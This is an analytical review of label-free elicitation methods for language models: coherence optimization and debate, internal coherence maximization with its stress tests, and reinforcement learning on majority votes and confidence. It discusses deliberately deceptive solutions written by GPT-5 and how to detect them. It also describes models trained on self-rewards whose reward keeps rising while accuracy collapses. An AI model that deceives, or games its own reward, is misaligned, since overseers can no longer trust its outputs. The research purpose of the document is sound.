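In debate, copies of a model argue for opposite sides of a claim. Qiu and colleagues treat the two arguments as answers to two questions, and each side rewrites its argument after reading the other's. If the sides take turns, this procedure is exactly a Gibbs sampler. It leaves out the judge who picks a winner in most debate proposals.

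In the algorithm they write out, however, both sides rewrite their arguments at the same time, each replying to the other's previous one. The convergence proof does not carry over to this version, although they consider it unaffected. The two current arguments belong to separate chains of replies, so in the long run they are independent. In the sauce example at β = 1, this debate would produce mayonnaise for both only 9% of the time. About as often, it would combine mustard on burgers with mayonnaise on fries, which has probability zero. Pairing each argument with the one it replied to would restore the exact relation.

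In bootstrapping, the model answers the questions in sequence, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises them. At β = 1 this gives the same distribution as the Gibbs sampler. At other values it only approximates that distribution, because sharpening one answer ignores how well the later answers will fit. The table shows how often each method should give mayonnaise for both.

| β | Gibbs sampler, long run | Bootstrapping |
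|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 42% | 27% |
| 4 | 68% | 21% |

Qiu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two distributions is at most proportional to |β − 1| when β is close to 1. Their proof assumes that, after enough earlier answers, the next prediction no longer depends on their content. The next prediction would then be the same after a long list of true answers as after a long list of false ones, which rules out much of the mutual support that coherence is meant to measure.

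Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a close variant of coherence optimization, searches for answers that predict one another. It scores each answer given all the others, both earlier and later. The two methods' scores should agree when there are so many questions that a few more answers hardly change any prediction.

Coherence and ICM's mutual predictability score can rank a labelling differently when it is unlikely overall but its parts imply one another. Suppose mayonnaise for both had a probability of 1% and the four other possible combinations had 24.75% each. Mayonnaise for both would have a coherence of −6.6, against −2.0 for each of the others. Its mutual predictability score would be 0, the highest possible, because each mayonnaise answer makes the other certain. The others would score −2. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar worry in philosophy, that beliefs which justify one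 another may be circular.

### The objective with labels

When N of the answers are known, Qiu and colleagues choose the labelling that maximises

accuracy on the N known answers − √[ (2L + log e + log(1/δ)) / 2N ].

Here δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and the logarithms are to base 2. (Their main text prints a minus sign before log(1/δ) and their appendix a plus sign. The plus sign must be right, since a guarantee can't become stronger by having to hold more often.)

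This has the same form as the Occam's Razor rule that found the good classifier in the Grünwald-Langford problem. Both divide a code length by 2N and take the square root, which a two-part code does not do.

In that problem, with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the good classifier has an accuracy of 0.8 and a one-bit name, so it scores 0.74. The bad classifier has a perfect record but a 619-bit name, so it scores 0.21. A classifier with a perfect record would win only if its name were shorter than about 66 bits. The corresponding limit is 188 bits for the Occam rule and about 718 for MDL. With labels, coherence regularization is therefore consistent, but it penalizes long names more than it needs to.

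The guarantee requires a code chosen before anyone sees the labels. Qiu and colleagues recommend taking the probabilities from a model already trained on the labelled examples. Those examples can't also supply the accuracy term, because a model that had memorised them would encode them in almost no bits. Keeping some labels out of training would solve this.

### Where the model can be wrong

The hypothesis class here contains every possible labelling, so it always contains the correct one. The prior is the pretrained model's distribution over labellings, and it can be wrong. Enough labels would outweigh a bad prior, but a learner with few or no labels cannot rely on this.

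Proposition 5.4 measures the damage by L*, the code length of the correct labelling. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen labelling satisfies

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[ (4L* + 2 log e + 2 log(1/δ)) / N ].

The table gives the guarantee for 1,000 questions and 1,000 labels at δ = 0.05. The last column shows the standard Occam's Razor bound for the same problem, with natural logarithms and without the extra factors of two.

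| Bits per question for the correct labelling | Total bits | Accuracy guaranteed by Proposition 5.4 | Accuracy guaranteed by the Occam bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | none | 58% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 36% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 77% | 93% |

These guarantees are weaker than they look. The theorem assumes that the labelled questions are drawn at random with repeats allowed, so 1,000 labels cover about 632 of the 1,000 questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, a learner that memorised those answers and guessed the rest at random would get about 82% right. The last row also assumes a model that would get at least 99% of the answers right if it saw the correct answers to all earlier questions. This is because a true answer with a probability below 1/2 takes more than one bit to encode, so a total of 10 bits allows fewer than ten such answers among the 1,000.

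The guarantee is much more useful when one rule answers many questions. If the correct labelling of 100,000 questions takes only 10 bits in total, because the model learns the rule after a few answers, then 1,000 labels still guarantee 77% accuracy. Memorising those labels would cover only 1% of the questions.

### Maximising coherence alone

In practice, the Gibbs sampler maximises coherence without any accuracy term. No data remain to contradict a labelling, so the model's prior decides everything.

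Suppose the correct labelling of 1,000 yes-or-no questions takes 500 bits, while answering yes every time takes 100 bits and is right half the time. With 1,000 labels, the correct labelling scores 0.29 on the labelled objective and the all-yes labelling scores 0.18. With fewer than about 600 labels, the all-yes labelling scores higher. With no labels it always scores higher, and each further question adds 0.4 bits to its lead if each labelling still takes the same number of bits per question. Changing β doesn't help identify the correct labelling, because it doesn't change how the labellings rank by coherence.

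Qiu and colleagues reply that the model's training data can take the place of the labels. Their Theorem 5.8 is the chain rule of probability:

log P(new | old) + log P(old) = log P(new) + log P(old | new).

Here "old" means the correct answers the model trained on, and "new" means the answers the sampler is choosing. Since log P(old) is fixed, the most coherent new answers are the ones that maximize the sum of log P(new) and log P(old | new). This sum is higher when the new answers are likely on their own and help predict the old ones.

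So there is a data term after all, but the total is that of a two-part code, with no square root. This is the form that failed in the Grünwald-Langford problem. Conjecture 5.9 is meant to close the gap. It proposes that maximising coherence alone becomes equivalent to the labelled objective in large samples if the number of new questions is about

¼ × (c²/r) × (number of old answers),

where r is the number of bits per new answer. To get c, divide the number of bits per old answer by the error rate when a model trained only on the new answers predicts the old ones. If old and new answers take 0.5 bits each and the error rate is 10%, there should be 12.5 new questions for each old answer. At an error rate of 20%, there should be about three.

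The number of questions sets the balance between the two terms. Adding questions gives more weight to finding likely new answers and less to predicting the old ones, much as extra unlabelled cases pulled the naive Bayes classifier away from its labels in the baby example. Qiu and colleagues support the conjecture with a heuristic argument, which assumes that log probability rises linearly with accuracy and that the trade-off between the terms has diminishing returns. They also suggest finding the best number of questions by trial, but this requires a way to measure accuracy.

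Only old answers to questions like the new ones count. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that when the model has seen few such questions, too many new ones can reduce accuracy by an arbitrarily large amount. Labels are often hardest to get for the kinds of questions the model has rarely seen.

### What the optimality theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues also argue that a pretrained model is the best source of probabilities. Theorem 5.5 concerns the labelled objective with any prior P. For any distribution Q over labellings, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy is at least about

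(average accuracy under Q) − √[2 log(1/δ) / N] − √[2 / (N log(1/δ))] × [H(Q) + D(Q‖P)].

H(Q) is the entropy of Q. The printed theorem gives it the wrong sign, but this doesn't affect the choice of prior because only the KL divergence D(Q‖P) depends on P. The bound is highest when P is as close as possible to Q. If the correct labellings are drawn from Q, the best prior is the closest available approximation to Q.

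The theorem requires log(1/δ) to be much larger than the labelling's code length. For a labelling of 10 bits, log(1/δ) might be 100, which means a failure probability of 2^(−100). With 1,000 labels, the middle term alone reduces the guaranteed accuracy by 45 percentage points. For a labelling of 500 bits and the same ratio, the bound is negative with 10,000 labels or fewer.

A higher lower bound doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, and the theorem compares only methods that penalise description length. The theorem also doesn't prove that a pretrained model is close to the distribution of correct labellings. Pretraining brings a model closer to what people write, which includes their mistakes. In the revised version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the optimality claim is "not yet empirically established". They propose testing coherence against other kinds of regularization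 using the same amount of compute.

### Experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Resampling one answer at a time is slow, so in each round they put a random share γ of the current answers in the prompt and resampled the rest. With γ = 0.25, accuracy on 100 questions rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but this figure is partly luck because it takes the highest of 40 noisy scores, and a user without labels couldn't tell which round was best.

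This shortcut should be closest to the Gibbs sampler when γ is near 1, because each new answer depends on almost all the others. Yet accuracy reached only 27.7% with γ = 0.85, and the largest gain came from the setting where the approximation should be worst.

When they resampled using only the current answers, accuracy varied more between runs, and some runs suffered mode collapse, in which the outputs lose their variety. They say the collapse happens because the sampler can move towards answers with high coherence and low accuracy. They therefore drew each new answer from an equal mixture of two distributions, one based on the current answers and one on the initial context. This reduced the problem, but the sampler no longer has the long-run distribution that the theorem describes.

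In another set of runs, Qiu and colleagues also tested the model on 200 questions that never entered the prompt. Accuracy on these questions rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, with little difference between values of γ, so the benefit extends to new questions. Accuracy on the original kind of question ended at 44.9% for γ = 0.25 and 40.4% for γ = 0.85, far above the 35.6% and 27.7% in the earlier runs. They describe the setup as the same, but the standard errors are at most one percentage point, so something else must have changed.

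Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% on GSM8K with different prompts, so the gains may come largely from getting the model to use skills it already had.

In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to applied maths problems and also deliberately deceptive ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems did more to predict one another, as measured by

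coherence − (sum of the separate log probabilities).

This is a promising way to detect deception, but it is not evidence for maximising coherence. Coherence is the sum of the two quantities, and one favoured the honest solutions while the other favoured the deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues also caution that deception nobody asked for might look different.

Qiu and colleagues then compared chat models, reasoning models, and base models, which have only learned to predict text, as priors. All came from the Qwen3 family. Each prior scored eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions. The researchers checked how well these scores matched the eight models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Small priors of all three kinds did about equally well. The trend with size was most favourable for base models, then reasoning models, then chat models. This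 fits the advice to use a prior close to the data, but eight popularity ratings are weak evidence about truth.

### Answers that are coherent but false

One objection is that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that the search starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal about the world. False answers that conflict with this knowledge have low coherence from the start, and better reasoning should expose subtler contradictions. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the best set of answers.

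The reply works for a falsehood that conflicts with most of the training data, but less well when the data contain the same error many times. Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one, in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The score was the correct solution's share of the probability when compared with every wrong solution the error generator could produce. A model that only copied the training frequencies would score 50%.

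The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59% when the errors were random. When all the errors in each type of problem came from a single false rule, no model preferred the correct solutions. The scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter.

Krestnikov also compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 87% of pairs. This overstates the preference for truth, because random errors split their probability among about 12 possible forms, making each one unlikely. But the split does give the correct solution an advantage in coherence optimization, which searches for the single most likely labelling. The correct solution loses this advantage when the error is consistent, because a consistent error has only one form.

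These models were tiny, and true statements on the internet may be more common than any one false alternative. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, did lose to the correct solutions by 55.6% to 44.4%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Two experiments also failed to show that compression causes the preference for correct answers. Still, the results count against relying on pretraining to make every consistent falsehood unlikely.

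A labelling can also be coherent because it tracks a property other than the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods on political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were true, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. These methods included a form of bootstrapping that repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels.

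Canavan and colleagues added a character to maths problems who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They suspect that the methods follow whatever feature is most salient to the model. But bootstrapping didn't always do this. When the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, only bootstrapping produced labels that matched explicitness clearly more closely than toxicity.

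Labels based on political leaning may contain no contradiction for better reasoning to find. Qiu and colleagues saw something similar with style. They ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as one from someone who had just lost a job. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until one about photosynthesis included the phrase "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They had picked the setup that showed this effect most clearly, and two others showed the same trend less consistently.

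Their historical example also suggests that coherence needs outside input. They argue that people recognised the moral defence of slavery as wrong because it conflicted with new ideas about universal human rights. In that account, the conflict appeared only after the new ideas did, but a sampler that keeps rewriting answers to a fixed set of questions receives no new observations.

### Coherence as invariance

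Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, use "coherent" in a narrower sense, for a model that keeps the same distribution of answers when the input changes but the task doesn't, as in a paraphrase. Their method replaces the original model with the closest coherent one, as measured by a Bregman divergence, a family that includes KL divergence and squared distance. If the ideal model is coherent and the permitted models form a convex set, the replacement is at least as close to the ideal as the original was by that measure.

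Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to yes on a question and 0.5 to yes on its paraphrase. The closest coherent model, under squared distance with equal weights, assigns 0.7 to yes on both. If yes is correct, the total squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.18. If no is correct, it falls from 1.06 to 0.98. The reduction is 0.08 in both cases, so the guarantee holds whichever answer is correct, but the method doesn't show which one is.

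Accuracy can fall while the distance to the ideal model shrinks. If "yes" is correct and the model originally gives it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 on two versions of a question, averaging moves both to 0.4, so the model now gets both versions wrong instead of one. A model that confidently gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase is already coherent in this sense, so it doesn't change.

Mohri and colleagues enforce agreement only between versions of the same task, so their method doesn't reward answering a physics question in the style of an emotional one. But someone must know which changes leave the task the same, and the method can't use answers to one question as evidence about another. Qiu and colleagues allow any answer to support any other. This can reveal errors that paraphrasing would miss, but it also lets answers that share a bias support each other.

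## Internal coherence maximization and its stress tests

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) labels a set of claims by searching for labels that a language model can predict from one another. On three standard benchmarks, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels, or better than models trained on human labels. But much simpler methods come close to the same results, and on harder datasets label-free methods often pick out something other than the truth.

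### Scoring and searching for labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model and a list of claims that need the label true or false. They score a set of labels by

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where mutual predictability is

Σ log P(label i | claim i and all the other labelled claims).

This sum is the negative of the log loss from leave-one-out cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, the held-out labels come from a source outside the model, so they can expose overfitting. ICM can change the held-out labels too, so a high score shows only that the model can predict each label well from the others.

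The contradictions are simple. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B can't be better than A.

There are far too many labellings to compare, so ICM uses a form of simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the other labelled claims.
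3. If the new label contradicts another one, try the consistent combinations for those two claims and keep the best.
4. Accept the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, accept with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a search temperature that declines over time.
5. Go back to step 2. At the end, fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth.

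Step 3 is needed because the score barely penalises contradictions. α is usually 50, so in the printed formula a contradictory pair lowers the score no more than a drop of 0.04 in the sum of log probabilities would. In practice, maximising the score alone left many contradictions.

### The same label for everything

The consistency rule also prevents a worse outcome, in which ICM gives every claim the same label, making each label easy to predict from the others. Without the rule, this almost always happened on Alpaca, where the model judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, but it was rare on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

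*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly uniform labels affect a model. Six base models saw eight examples with the same label, then a question whose answer was the other label. None answered correctly more than 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. One model still had 42% accuracy when seven of the eight labels agreed, but 0% when all eight did.

When every example had the same meaningless label, such as "foo", the models repeated it with a probability above 92%. At 92%, each further label takes 0.12 bits to encode. A correct labelling whose answers each have a probability of 80% takes 0.32 bits per label, so the uniform labelling would compress much better.

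In Alpaca, every pair of responses appears in both orders, and exactly one order can be true. The consistency rule therefore requires half of the examples to be labelled true, which rules out giving every example the same label. ICM is given no labels, but this rule still gives it outside information about the correct ones.

### Results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on 2,000 to 2,600 claims per task. In the GSM8K task, the model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. Golden labels are the benchmark's own correct labels.

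| Task | Accuracy before training | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (golden) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human) |

The Alpaca result is weaker evidence that ICM outperforms people than it seems, because each human training label came from one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four. ICM predicted a group's choice better than a single annotator did.

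Wen and colleagues also trained a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on ICM labels. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. Their blog post, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, originally made the stronger claim that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart.

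With the stronger model, human labels also produced the better reward model. On two hard test sets, most reward models scored near chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues expect this pattern on tasks where the model has little hidden ability for ICM to bring out.

### How much simpler methods achieve

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which parts of ICM produce the gains. They measured how much each method closed the gap between an untrained model and one with golden labels.

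| Method | Gap closed by examples in the prompt | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistent labels | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The prompts in the first row contained only two examples, labelled at random. Random labels can't be compressed and carry no information about which claims are true, but a base model can still learn from the examples what the task is and what form the answer should take. So more than half of the apparent gain doesn't require coherence. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example performed within a percentage point of golden examples.

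Compressibility may still explain part of the remaining gain. On GSM8K, random labels in the prompt raised accuracy to about 61%, and golden labels raised it to about 68%. Bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back as examples, closed much of that gap. It probably increases mutual predictability, though it doesn't maximise it directly, since the model chooses each new label after seeing earlier ones. Enforcing consistency also helps, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of compression.

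Wen and colleagues gave a different argument for coherence. They changed labels at random until the new set was exactly as accurate as the ICM set, and these labels worked much worse as examples. But random changes also put errors on easy claims, where they conflict with what the model already knows, while ICM's errors are more likely to fall on hard claims. The comparison shows that it matters which labels are wrong, but coherence is only one possible reason why.

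Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information about the correct answers, because its consistency rule used them to decide which claims must have the same label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked wrong. A model that knows London is a capital would therefore have to mark Saint Petersburg wrong too, even if it knew nothing about that city. Some of the 90.9% may come from this leak.

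They couldn't reproduce ICM itself with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. A user without labels wouldn't know to stop at 75%. ICM is also slow, because checking one new label requires recomputing the probabilities of all the others. Labelling those 256 claims took hours on four high-end chips.

With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, golden labels added roughly ten more percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a larger set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while the model's own labels only bring out what it already knows.

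### Later results on morals and opinions

Other researchers have had more success with ICM. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to moral judgments with four base models. On everyday morality, ICM raised one small model's accuracy from 67% to 96%. The gains were smallest on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, where the same model went from 49% to 60%.

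They also report that ICM cut errors about human rights to 4.1%, from 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for chat models. The models must say whether each of 213 groups has each of 38 rights, and any failure to affirm a right counts as an error. This is a poor test of ICM because labelling everything true, the outcome that the consistency rule is meant to prevent elsewhere, would get a perfect score.

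*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM labels matched golden labels on survey questions from 13 countries (71.7% against 71.2%) and on questions about American politics (81.9% against 81.0%). Equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse on both. However, Mahbub and colleagues also made these labels by random changes, so the same objection applies.

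The method needs a capable model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ICM examples made predictions worse than no examples on three of four datasets. Even with the large model, they didn't significantly improve predictions for Nigeria and Russia, and they made predictions worse for Brazil.

### When another concept is easier to find

Wen and colleagues built one task that ICM was bound to fail. They had a model write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they defined that one as better. ICM's only instruction was to judge which poem was better, and its accuracy was no better than chance.

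The correct labelling was available here, and it may have had a short description, since a model could learn the rule from examples. But many other rules for judging poems are just as easy to describe, and nothing in the task favours the correct one. The learner lacks data, whereas in the Grünwald-Langford problem MDL had enough data but used it badly.

When no concept is specified, ICM's labels may follow a concept that nobody chose. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* ran ICM on a set of moral dilemmas. When asked to explain its labels, the model described a contrast between restraint and assertive, duty-bound action. A model's account of its own labels is weak evidence, but this contrast sounds more like a major difference between the dilemmas than a judgment about which actions are right.

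Canavan and colleagues tested the more worrying case, in which the prompt names the right concept but another concept is more salient. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They also tested linear probes, which search for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates true claims from false ones. One kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches for a direction that gives confident and opposite readings when "yes" and "no" follow the same claim.

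In the maths problems, a professor agreed with a random solution. A calculation with made-up probabilities shows how code length could explain the drop in accuracy. If the model can predict agreement with the professor with 95% confidence but correctness with only 75%, then 1,000 labels take 74 bits when they follow the professor and 415 bits when they are correct. The professor's labelling is much shorter, although it is right only half the time.

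This only loosely resembles MDL's preference for a bad classifier, because the class of labellings always contains the correct one. Canavan and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than code length, and most of their probes don't minimise a code length. They have no separate measure of salience, so they infer that the methods follow salient features from the same accuracy drops that this is meant to explain.

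### When nearly all the labels are the same

Someone looking for malicious code will usually have many harmless examples and few malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They trained each method on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe and measured how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where chance is 0.5.

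No method that used a training set with 99% or 100% safe examples scored above 0.75. Scores were already low with balanced sets, partly because the methods responded to other salient features such as length (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026).

A prior that expects equal numbers of true and false labels may be wrong. The bootstrapping procedure of Shrivastava and colleagues fills its prompt with such a balanced set. If only 10 of 1,000 sequences are malicious and the prompt contains 64 labelled malicious, at least 54 of those labels are wrong. Dropping the assumption of balance brings back the uniform labelling, which here labels every sequence benign and would be 99% accurate but never catch an attack.

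A wrong prior can't explain all of CCS's results. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did much worse when trained on only correct maths solutions than on a balanced set, as they expected. To their surprise, training it on only incorrect solutions worked as well as training it on a balanced set, or better.

### When a question has no right answer

The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims that express values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give confident scores to the maths claims and uncertain scores to the political ones. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variance in truth scores that came from the maths claims. This share is 50% if the scores for both kinds of claim have the same distribution, and would be 80% if the averages were equal but the political scores had a quarter of the variance of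 the maths scores.

Every label-free method stayed below 60%, even though some separated right from wrong maths solutions well. Bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some probes learned to tell maths from politics rather than true answers from false ones, which may be a side effect of mixing two such different kinds of text.

Every labelling has to call each claim true or false, so no labelling of the political claims is supported by knowledge. The closest statistical case is becoming falsely certain of one of two equally wrong hypotheses about a coin, but which hypothesis is favoured changes from one data set to the next. A political leaning learned in pretraining could lead the model to give the same answers every time.

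### Ensembles, easy labels and a few real ones

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that some would detect the right concept. They used up to 256 probes, either random directions or the main directions of variation in the activations, and reversed any probe that disagreed with the rest more than half of the time. The second was to use labels from an easy task, judging whether one number is larger than another. They added these labels to the training of CCS or used them to weight the probes in an ensemble.

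Neither remedy was reliable. On political statements, ensembles of the main directions were the only methods whose labels matched factual correctness more closely than they matched political leaning. On comments where the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the same ensembles still tended to label by toxicity. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between probes, but if most of the probes respond to the same wrong feature, the average will too, much as bagging fails in the Grünwald-Langford problem.

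A probe trained only on the easy labels did best at detecting malicious commands when the other methods had mostly safe examples. The probe never trained on those examples, so the mix of safe and malicious ones couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Easy labels show the learner which concept the user means, but they help only if the model represents that concept the same way on the hard task.

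Real labels for the task itself may help more. For the three countries where ICM had done worst, Mahbub and colleagues supplied one real label in each of four cross-validation runs. They chose the question whose label was hardest to predict from the others. For Nigeria, accuracy on new questions rose by more than 30 percentage points, to 70%. When they chose the question at random, accuracy reached only 42%.

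The labellings became less coherent as they became more accurate, so the search had previously been favouring labels that were coherent but wrong. Some of the improvement could be luck, because Mahbub and colleagues picked these countries for their low scores and used a single random seed. Coherence was still informative once some labels were fixed. Mahbub and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which question to label, and in all three countries the method that produced the most coherent labelling also produced the most accurate one.

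## Reinforcement learning on majority votes and confidence

Reinforcement learning changes the model, whereas internal coherence maximization changes the labels and keeps the model that scores them fixed. The model writes several responses to a question, a reward function scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. When the reward depends only on the model's own responses, accuracy usually rises at first but often falls again with long training on many questions. Some models end up giving the same answer to every question.

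### Rewards without an answer key

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) divides these rewards into those based on the model's confidence and those based on agreement among its responses. The table compares five of these rewards with code length. A response consists of the reasoning and the final answer, and a token is a word or part of one.

| Reward | What it measures | Relation to code length |
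|---|---|---|
| Probability | Probability of the whole response | Equals 2^(−bits for the response) |
| Average log probability | Log probability divided by the number of tokens | Minus the bits per token |
| Low entropy | How concentrated the next-token probabilities are | Minus the bits per token the model expects to need, whichever tokens it then picks |
| Self-certainty | KL divergence of the next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution | Bits needed for a random token, minus a constant |
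| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Only indirect |

The first two rewards depend directly on the code length of the response. With many samples, majority voting picks the final answer with the shortest code length, based on its total probability across all responses. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in one wording with probability 10%, and gives the right answer in 100 different responses with probability 0.5% each. The wrong response takes 3.3 bits and each right one takes 7.6, so the probability reward favours the wrong answer. But the right answer has a total probability of 50%, or a code length of one bit, so it wins the majority vote.

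The choice of model used to measure code length also matters. The theory of self-training in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the log probability under the original model, which never changes. Most of the rewards that He and colleagues studied use the current model instead. Training can then raise the reward by changing the code until the model's usual answers have short codes, whether or not those answers are right.

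### Why training sharpens the model

He and colleagues derive the effect of majority voting from a standard training objective. Suppose each update maximises

average reward − τ × D(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the model before the update, π is the model after it, and τ sets the penalty for changing the model. For a response y with reward r(y), define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With natural logarithms, the objective then equals

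τ ln Z − τ × D(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is best when the divergence is zero, so the ideal update is π = π*.

Under majority voting, this update multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/τ) before rescaling. The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/τ) with each update, and by e^(k/τ) after k updates.

For example, let τ = 1 and suppose the model gives one answer to a question with probability 50% and another with probability 30%, with the remaining 20% spread over other answers. The table shows the probability of the correct answer when it is the first of these and when it is the second.

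| Updates | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.4% |

The reward rises equally in both cases. Real training takes smaller steps, so the proof assumes only that each step moves at least a fixed fraction of the way to the ideal update and that the majority answer never changes. The probability of that answer then converges to 1, and the lines of reasoning that lead to it keep their relative probabilities.

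The penalty in this theorem applies to changes from the latest model. If it always applied to changes from the original model, training would stop at the result in the row for one update.

He and colleagues tested the prediction on four maths problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the responses rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. For other rewards they only sketch a proof, which works when a more probable response always gets a higher reward. Self-certainty doesn't have this property and would need a separate analysis.

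The theorem explains why accuracy can rise but not why it later falls. It assumes that the majority answer to each question stays the same, so accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the original majority was right. For one question of each kind in the table, average accuracy rises from 40% to 50% and stays there. Accuracy can rise and then collapse to near zero only if training also turns right majorities into wrong ones.

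### Knowledge that is hard to reach

Self-training can't create information, so Huang and colleagues ask why it should help. They answer that a model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can be very hard. Suppose 60% of responses begin with "A" and then split evenly among ten continuations, while 40% begin with "B" and all continue the same way. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces a response with probability 6%, although the "B" response has probability 40%.

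Training can do this search in advance. One method samples many responses to each question, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes the model on it. Huang and colleagues prove that this works about as well as any method can, provided the original model gives its most likely response enough probability. Reinforcement learning can avoid that requirement by exploring. Sharpening doesn't have to put all the probability on one response, because once a response has a probability above one half, choosing the most likely token at each step always finds it.

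These guarantees concern finding the most probable response, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses. This beat token-by-token choice in 24 of the 42 combinations and did worse in the other 18, with relative changes in accuracy from −15% to +127%. Sharpening should help when correct responses are noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. This was true for one model on maths problems, but the mixed results suggest that it often isn't.

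### Accuracy rises and then falls

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for changing the model and the number of responses per question, but accuracy eventually fell under almost every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

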